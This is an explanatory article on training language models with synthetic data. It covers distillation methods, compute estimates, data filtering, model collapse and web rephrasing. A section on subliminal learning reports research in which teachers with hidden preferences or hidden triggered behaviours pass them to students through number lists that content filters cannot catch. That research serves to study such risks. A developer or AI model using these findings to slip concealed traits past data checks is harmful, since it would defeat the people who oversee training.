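# Training language models on the outputs of other models, and counting the compute behind them

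## What it means to train one model on another's outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting it to predict existing text, and for most of the field's history people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now also use an existing model, the teacher, to write, rewrite or solve part of the training material. They keep the outputs that pass some check and train a new model, the student, on these outputs, which are called synthetic data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes synthetic data as arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day.

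### How developers build a language model

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US government commission on China wrote for Congress, gives the example of splitting "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A model uses its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

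Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. It yields a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a person, a program or another model grades them. Training then makes the better-graded attempts more probable. A teacher's text can enter at any of these stages. It may be a rewritten web page, a finished answer, or a reasoning trace (the steps that many current models write out before they answer).

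### Two rules for counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. For each token a model reads or writes, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N FLOP per token, or about 2ND for D tokens.

Training takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone. The forward pass produces the prediction, and a backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025) derives that the backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The total is about 6ND.

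Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Writing a thousand-token answer with the trained model takes 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Writing three billion such answers would therefore take as much compute as the pretraining.

The rules also give the compute needed to train one model on another's outputs. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters generates a billion tokens, and a student with 7 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹. With one training pass, generation takes more compute than training whenever the teacher has more than three times the student's parameters. Generation's share of the compute rises if the developer discards some of the outputs and falls if several students train on the same text.

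Both rules are approximations. The field took them from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which left out the embedding tables that turn tokens into numbers. It also left out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text, which was reasonable for the 1,024-token passages used in the paper. By the paper's formula, in a model 4,096 units wide (a common width at 7 billion parameters), the length-dependent term equals the 2N term at around 49,000 tokens. The rule therefore undercounts the compute for very long reasoning traces.

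Mixture-of-experts models need a different N because they send each token through only some of their parts, the "experts". Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of AI models, counts only the active experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for any one token, so processing a token takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Counting all 235 billion would give more than ten times that.

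The same number of FLOP can also cost different amounts of money. To convert FLOP to cost, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. For the same reason, a FLOP that a teacher model uses to generate text probably costs more than one used in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

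### Three things called distillation

People use the word "distillation" for three different procedures. Suppose the subject is the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", and treat each word as one token. After "is", the teacher and a half-trained student might give the next token these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 0.90 | 0.10 |
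| Dar | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Arusha | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In imitation, the student receives only the sentence the teacher wrote. After "is", the target gives "Dodoma" probability 1 and every other token probability 0, so "Dar" (the start of Dar es Salaam, a near miss) counts as just as wrong as "Paris". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for "Dodoma", here about 2.3, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Imitation is ordinary pretraining or fine-tuning on text written by a model, so any developer who can get the text can do it.

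In logit distillation, the target is the teacher's whole column of probabilities. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities. From a single target, the student learns that "Dodoma" is very probably right, that "Dar" is the most likely error and that nearly everything else is very unlikely. The loss measures the distance between the teacher's column and the student's at every position in the text. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities and, in the standard form, two models with the same vocabulary.

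With enough text, imitation and logit distillation both train the student to match the teacher's distribution. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of its experiments, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of that distribution. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, about 900 completions would begin with "Dodoma" and 80 with "Dar", and a student trained on all of them would, on average, learn from the teacher's probabilities. A single sample gives the student only one draw from the distribution. The two methods also stop being equivalent when the developer filters the samples, as most developers do.

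In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead of the teacher. The student in the table would probably write "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam". The developer then runs the teacher on that sentence to get the probability it assigns to each token. In Thinking Machines' version, a token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. "Dar" scores about −2.2, so training makes the student less likely to write it in that position. "Es" and "Salaam" score close to zero because both models give them a high probability after "Dar". Thinking Machines found this pattern in a real case, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer was not penalized because it was predictable by then.

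A grader in reinforcement learning would have marked the whole sentence wrong with one number, without showing which word was wrong. On-policy distillation gives a number for every token, but in this form it lowers the probability of a bad token without identifying a good replacement, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. If the student gave "Dodoma" almost no chance to begin with, it would get little help in finding it.

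In public debate, "distillation" usually means imitation, in which one model is trained on text that another has written. According to Interconnects, logit distillation is not possible through the APIs of commercial models (the interfaces through which outside programs send prompts and receive text), because they do not expose the necessary information. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) introduces the dispute between American and Chinese developers with the example of a teacher model that rates a picture as 85% likely to be a motorcycle and 12% likely to be an e-bike. The example illustrates logit distillation well, but it can mislead readers about the dispute, because developers collect text from a rival's chatbot, not probabilities like these.

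### From steering wheels to chatbots

Training by imitation is older than language models, and the first models trained this way imitated people. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a small neural network that took under five minutes to learn to steer a van by watching a human driver. An earlier version had learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, an early case of synthetic data. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that this version failed on a sharp bend when the drawn roads curved less than the real one. Learning from a human driver caused a different problem, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and the network never saw how to get back there. Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra views of a van off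 its line, and corrected the steering direction for each.

Donald Michie named this kind of learning behavioural cloning. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes autopilots derived from the logs of three people who each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times. The autopilots flew more smoothly than the people because the learning program had removed the people's inconsistent actions, but they could fail entirely in situations the logs didn't cover.

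A student model that trains on its teacher's text has the same problem. One early mistake leaves it continuing a passage that the teacher would never have written. For imitation learning in general, Song and Zheng cite a worst case in which a small error rate ε on the expert's own path makes the total loss grow as εT² over T steps. In 2011, robotics researchers addressed this with DAgger, a method in which the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner has actually reached. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

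The word "distillation" comes from a separate line of work on shrinking models so that they take less compute to run. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed in 2006 that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and named it. They argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used generated text in place of probabilities.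 They ran a translation model over its training set, kept approximately the most probable translation of each sentence, and trained the student model on those translations as if people had written them.

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) brought imitation to chatbots at a price a university group could afford. The team started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it generate 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on this set. The run took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost under $100 to rent for that time. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times.

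That near-tie is weak evidence that the two models were equally able. The judges were five of the project's student authors, and the prompts were single requests for things like emails and social media posts, where fluent writing matters a lot. Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and Taori and colleagues called hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, a common failure of the model. They also barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

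### Who paid for the ability

Alpaca's price covers very little of the computation behind it. Eight A100s, each running at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, can perform at most 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours. Meta had already used at least 1,500 times as much to pretrain LLaMA 7B on about a trillion tokens, the 4.2 × 10²² FLOP of the worked example. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind text-davinci-003, but the same rule gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for its predecessor GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Later teachers have taken far more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

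Marginal compute is what a developer uses to make one more student when the teacher and the base model already exist. Cumulative compute is all the compute that contributed to the student's abilities, under a stated rule for what to include. Alpaca's marginal compute is tiny. Its cumulative compute is at least thousands of times larger, and its developers paid for almost none of the difference. Interconnects describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute". Because training the student takes far less compute than training the teacher did, a figure for how much compute an ability requires can be off by orders of magnitude, depending on whether it includes a training run that somebody else paid for.

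## How training data is generated and filtered

Developers still make synthetic data with roughly the same sequence of steps that produced Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They collect seeds (documents, topics or questions to write from), turn them into prompts, sample outputs from the teacher, check the outputs, remove duplicates and mix what remains with other data. Alpaca's pipeline was adapted from the one that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had tried on GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*.

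### Seeds and prompts

Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, which Alpaca later reused. To get more, their program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, when GPT-3 wrote the input first, the inputs tended to share one label. For an exercise in spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences with no errors. The program therefore had GPT-3 choose the label first for these tasks and then write an input to match.

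Simple rules then removed instructions that resembled existing ones, instructions about images or graphs, and answers that only repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was right in 54%.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this half-wrong data, which GPT-3 had generated itself, still raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An OpenAI model trained on human-written answers scored 40.8. The original GPT-3 had mostly failed by rambling and not stopping, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

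The program changed the eight examples every time because a fixed prompt tends to produce similar outputs. If a teacher model names the heroine Lily in 20% of its children's stories, ten thousand requests will produce about two thousand stories about a Lily. The developer can make rare names more likely by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's probability distribution, but this also makes rare mistakes more likely.

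Changing the prompt changes the distribution of outputs, and the easiest way to change the prompt is to put a different seed in it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used web documents as seeds in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. Their model read a document, wrote an instruction that the document could answer, and later picked out the best pairs. SYNTH, a wholly synthetic pretraining set, also starts from Wikipedia articles. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes a method that removes duplicate topics from a list and then asks for an instruction of a given type on a given topic.

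Personas are another source of variety. The prompt describes an invented person, and the teacher writes a question that this person might ask. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), on Nvidia's framework for synthetic data, cites Nemotron-Personas, a collection aligned to real-world distributions. Developers can also sample constraints on the answer. Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data* reports that Nvidia used 23 prompts to generate prompts for its Nemotron model, some of which fixed the format of the reply. A thousand topics, 200 personas and 20 formats combine into four million prompts, but some combinations will make no sense, and a persona may change only the tone of a question. A subject missing from the seeds will also be rare in the output, however many prompts the developer builds from them.

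### Sampling and checking

In rejection sampling, the developer has the teacher model generate several outputs for each prompt and keeps only those that pass a check. A teacher that solves a problem one time in five can still supply training data, as long as the check identifies the correct solutions. One theory of why synthetic data works is that the check adds information that the teacher's text alone did not have.

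For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the generated code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Code can pass and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

For mathematics with known answers, a program compares the final answer with the reference and ignores the reasoning, so a flawed solution can pass. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. The problem is to find the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. The dice must show 5, 6 and 6, which can happen in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. The model's solution used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, and counted three orders instead of six, so it also reached 1/72.

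If nobody knows the answer to a problem, the developer can sample many solutions from the teacher and keep those that reach the most common answer. This majority vote works when the teacher's wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of attempts are right and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, the right answer will almost always be the most common after a few dozen attempts. But if half of all attempts rest on the same misreading of the question, the most common answer will be wrong, and taking more samples will only make that result more certain.

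Emails and essays have no final answer to check, so a model has to grade them. Nvidia trained a reward model to score each dialogue and dropped those below a threshold. Such graders miss many errors. Bansal and colleagues had stronger models judge, without the answer key, two weaker models' solutions to competition problems. More than 65% of the solutions were wrong before judging, and about 25% of those that passed were still wrong. Better checking doesn't always help. The OpenThoughts project, which collected reasoning traces from stronger models, gained little from filtering those models' answers.

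### What rejection costs

If a fraction *a* of the outputs passes, each kept example requires generating 1/*a* outputs on average. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, with answers of a thousand tokens and one training pass. Training the student on one such answer takes 4.2 × 10¹³ FLOP.

| Outputs accepted | Generations per kept example | Teacher's FLOP per kept example | Multiple of the student's training compute |
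|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 33 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 333 |

The pass rates of independent checks multiply, so three checks that each pass half of what they receive leave one output in eight. A grader as large as the teacher roughly doubles the total compute if it reads every candidate, because reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. Running the checks that need the least compute first reduces this total by leaving the grader fewer candidates to read.

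An average acceptance rate also doesn't show which problems remain in the data. If the teacher solves a problem in half its attempts, ten samples will almost certainly include a correct one. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and thirty samples raise it only to 45%. The filtered data therefore over-represents problems the teacher solves often, unless the developer uses more compute on the hard ones.

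### Many weak samples or a few strong ones

By the 2N rule, a model with 9 billion parameters can generate three answers with the compute that a model with 27 billion needs for one answer of the same length. Bansal and colleagues tested which is the better use of that compute, with Google's Gemma2 models of those two sizes. They took the 7,500 training problems in each of MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM-8K (school word problems). On a low compute budget they sampled three solutions per problem from the 9B model or one from the 27B model, and on a high budget they sampled thirty or ten. They kept the solutions with the correct final answer and fine-tuned three student models on each set for the same number of steps.

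The data were compared on coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution), diversity (the number of distinct correct solutions per problem) and false positives (kept solutions with faulty reasoning). The table gives the advantage of the 9B model's data at equal generation compute.

| Advantage of the 9B data | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
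|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, in points | +11 | +6 | +8 | +1 |
| Diversity, relative | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
| Accuracy of a separate 7B student, relative | +6.0% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Accuracy of the 9B model as student, relative | +3.8% | +2.0% | +1.5% | none |
| Accuracy of the 27B model as student, relative | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

The coverage result follows from repeated attempts. If the larger model solves a problem 50% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time, the smaller model's chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, which is higher than the larger model's chance in one attempt. However, human raters found more false positives, solutions with correct answers but bad reasoning, in the 9B data, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM-8K. Student models trained on the 9B data still had false-positive rates about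 as low as the other students.

The accuracy gains are relative, and small in absolute terms. The 7B student scored between 24% and 34% on MATH, so its 6% relative gain is at most two percentage points. Absolute scores are available for a repeat with Meta's Llama models, where using data from a 3B teacher instead of an 8B one raised the three students from 5.6% to 7.2%, from 31.6% to 33.2% and from 36.4% to 38.2%. On a test of 500 problems, each gain is eight or nine problems. Any one of them could be luck, but all three students did better with the smaller teacher's data.

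The gains were larger when Bansal and colleagues compared two commercial Google models at equal price instead of equal compute. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30, so one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. Flash covered 81% of the MATH problems and Pro covered 61%, and students trained on Flash's solutions outperformed those trained on Pro's by 11% to 32%. Training on five Flash solutions per problem also beat training on one from Pro, at about a seventh of the price. Prices include the seller's margin, so this comparison is weaker evidence about compute.

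The weaker teacher loses its advantage in some conditions. With equal numbers of samples, the stronger model's data produced better students, which Bansal and colleagues think is why developers had preferred strong teachers. On programming problems with the high budget, where both models had similar coverage, the separate 7B student did better on the 27B data. The 27B data was also slightly better in the Gemma comparison when solutions were not checked against an answer key, whether or not a model judged them instead. Flash kept its lead over Pro without the answer key, but two of the three students did better with five unchecked Flash solutions than with 35, because the larger set contained more wrong ones. The choice of teacher therefore depends on the quality of the check as well as the budget.

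### Removing duplicates and mixing

Many answers to the same easy problem pass the check, so the accepted outputs contain many near-copies. Wang and colleagues dropped any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one reached 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Comparing 52,445 instructions with one another takes about 1.4 billion comparisons. That number grows with the square of the collection's size, so for very large collections developers compute a short fingerprint of each text and compare only texts whose fingerprints partly match.

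Measures of word overlap miss paraphrases such as "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose some verses on the ocean." They can also count two arithmetic problems as copies when only the numbers differ. A developer can also remove too much data. When Bansal and colleagues cut their high-budget data from about eleven correct solutions per problem to one, all three student models got worse, even though the data covered the same problems.

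*Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that teacher models sometimes reproduce passages of their own training text word for word. These passages may be private or under copyright. To find them, the developer would need to search the teacher's training corpus, which outsiders rarely have.

Mixing combines the cleaned synthetic data with any available human text to form the final training set. Adding the Self-Instruct data to a large set of human-written tasks raised GPT-3's score from 49.5 to 51.6, so the two complemented each other. Mixing data from several teacher models is less reliable. When Bansal and colleagues split their budget between the 9B and 27B models, two of the three students did worse than when trained on the 9B data alone. Interconnects suggests this is because text from many models forces a student to learn phrases to which it would assign very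 low probability. Even so, popular datasets that mixed teachers were hard to beat in 2024.

Some pipelines run in rounds, with each new model influencing what the next one trains on. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one that generates a large bank of candidate prompts, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and uses a strong labeller to answer them. The pipeline then adds the answered prompts to all the earlier data and retrains the original base model rather than the latest version. Both steps are meant to prevent model collapse, which can build up over rounds.

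### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual decay of models that train on the output of their predecessors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the term widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

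The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without real text did worse, by an amount the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Performance fell only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. The generated text also drifted off topic. After a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, the next placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

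Part of the cause is sampling error. If a phrase has probability *q* and the model writes *M* samples, the phrase is missing from all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a one-in-a-million phrase and a million samples, that is about 37%. If the next model only copies the frequencies in those samples, it will never produce the missing phrase. Rare material therefore disappears first, and in this simplified case, repeating the process indefinitely leaves a single output. Real networks add further errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best fit.

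Shumailov's main experiment discards the old data after every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data with keeping it. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Test loss rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. Because adding stories also enlarges the training set, they ran a control in which the set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

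For linear regression, it can be proved that when each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulate, the error from round *i* has weight 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the all-synthetic control, the weights are 1/*i*, whose sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically. The "real" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later models there did not deteriorate because a fixed collection stayed in the training data, regardless of whether humans or machines had written it.

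Later papers disagree about how much protection accumulation gives, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When one chart showed error doubling and then levelling off, one research group called it collapse because the error had risen, and another said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays the decay. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. These results are compatible with a bounded error, since a model's error can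 stop rising and still be higher than it might have been.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives an exact condition for model collapse in a broad class of statistical models. Human data is a stable source, and so is any model that no longer changes. A model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable model that gets no data, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from a stable source and also from a second model that trains only on itself, and the first model collapses too. A student that learns only from a frozen teacher doesn't collapse, because it copies the teacher's errors once and they don't compound.

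The theory leaves out filtering, which developers of large models use heavily and which, according to Interconnects, prevents collapse in practice. But a filter that removes errors can also remove rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare data but not to decline catastrophically. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little text online would suffer earliest and most. That loss can begin with a single generation of synthetic data.

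### Traits that content filters miss

All the checks described so far examine the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that has no visible connection with them, and called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A hidden instruction makes the teacher favour owls. The teacher then continues short lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining lists, and it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

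Cloud and colleagues attributed this to a shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same parameter values. Under suitable conditions, a training step that makes such a student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its parameters towards the teacher's, so the student picks up other traits too. In their tests, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base model.

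Later work found that some transfer occurs even when this condition isn't met, though it is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in initialisation and in the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between different architectures. In one model family, random numbers drawn to match the teacher's number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so much of the signal there was how often the teacher produced each number.

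The effect also depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them; its rank sets how many directions the addition can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, and found that a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 addition named it 87% of the time. LoRA makes the effect much stronger but is not its cause, since full fine-tuning did transfer the preference once Feng and colleagues supplied far more lists, and Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning.

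Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained on what remained, improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number lists from that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and for none containing a man's name.

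The risk is therefore greatest for developers who train a student from the same base model as its teacher, as when a company uses one version of a model to write data for the next. Using a different base model offers less protection when the data is ordinary prose. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answered everyday requests, and a judge that had been given the preference removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Human and machine readers who later checked the remaining answers could often find faint traces of it.

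## Pretraining on text that a model rewrote or composed

Alpaca's 52,000 examples came after pretraining, when the base model could already write. Pretraining takes billions or trillions of tokens, and developers produce synthetic data on that scale in two ways. In rewriting, a teacher model restates a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. In composing, the teacher writes new text from a seed, which may be just a keyword.

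A teacher model that rewrites existing text, usually called a rephraser, can take its facts from that text, so it can be small. A teacher that composes new text has to take its facts from its own parameters, so it needs to be larger, and the student learns the teacher's factual errors.

### Rewriting web pages

The method became known through WRAP, short for web rephrase augmented pretraining. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrase passages from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each paraphrase used one of four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and abstruse prose, or questions and answers. They kept the passages to about 300 tokens because the model tended to drop information from longer ones. They mixed rewrites and original pages one to one, so that the model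 trained on the mixture would also learn to read text with typos and untidy formatting.

Maini and colleagues trained their largest students, which had 1.3 billion parameters, for 300 billion tokens, repeating the data as needed. A student given 85 billion tokens of C4 and the matching rewrites averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, while students given 85 or 170 billion tokens of C4 alone averaged 47.4% and 47.3%. On five tests of specialised knowledge, the three students averaged 45.5%, 43.1% and 43.5%, in the same order. Maini and colleagues concluded that rewriting produces an equivalent model with about a third of the compute, or a fifth of the data.

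A gain of two points can equal a threefold reduction in training time because the students trained on raw text had almost stopped improving. Even doubling their supply of web pages made hardly any difference. When the baseline's curve is that flat, a small change in accuracy corresponds to a large change in training time, so the threefold figure is uncertain. The perplexity figures are even less certain. The abstract of the first version gives an average improvement of more than 10% on the Pile, a varied collection of texts, while that of the published version gives more than 50%.

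Maini and colleagues argued that rewriting cannot give the student new knowledge and only helps it learn faster, but their largest gain fits this claim poorly. It was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a student trained only on rewrites scored 44.0% and students trained on raw C4 scored about 34%. Maini and colleagues suggested that the rephraser corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. If so, the student learned something from the teacher that the original pages did not contain.

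The threefold saving covers only the student's training. The researchers estimated that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours on A100 chips and that training one 1.3-billion-parameter student took about 6,000, though the training speed they report implies closer to 11,000. Generation used only about half as many FLOP as training (1.2 × 10²¹ against 2.3 × 10²¹), but it took more chip time because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text. Training one student of this size would therefore save less chip time than generation used. The researchers expected a single run to save as much as generation used at around 13 billion parameters, or at a smaller size with a smaller rephraser. Several students can also share the same rewrites.

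### Rewriting by the trillion tokens

Nvidia applied the method to web crawls from 2013 to 2024 to get more training text. The filters behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two widely used web collections, discard about 90% of the pages, so a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens has to repeat the remaining text many times, and returns diminish after about four passes. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion are rewrites by a model with 12 billion parameters.

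They sorted pages by quality. For the worst pages, they used a single prompt for a Wikipedia-style rewrite, meant to remove noise and errors, which reduced 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. For the best pages, they used five prompts, which asked for a Wikipedia-style rewrite, varied questions and answers, a condensed version, an extract of the knowledge in the page, and a list of its key facts. These turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. They left pages of middling quality unchanged for lack of time and computing resources. They then removed incomplete outputs and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".

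Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, 73% of them from the web collection being tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the model trained on the full Nemotron-CC collection scored 53.0%, and the one trained on DCLM scored 53.4%. A model trained on a subset of Nemotron-CC with only the best pages and their question-and-answer rewrites scored 59.0%. Another model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on as many tokens. Its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. Nemotron-CC also differs from the other collections in how Nvidia extracted and filtered the pages, so rewriting accounts for only part of these gains.

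The largest published speed-up comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Its August 2025 paper, *BeyondWeb*, describes students trained on 60% ordinary web text from the RedPajama collection and 40% rewrites in many formats. After 180 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, 7.1 points more than a student trained on RedPajama alone. It passed that student's final score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Its lead over a student trained with Nvidia's high-quality rewrites instead of DatologyAI's was 2.6 points, with a 2.7-fold speed-up.

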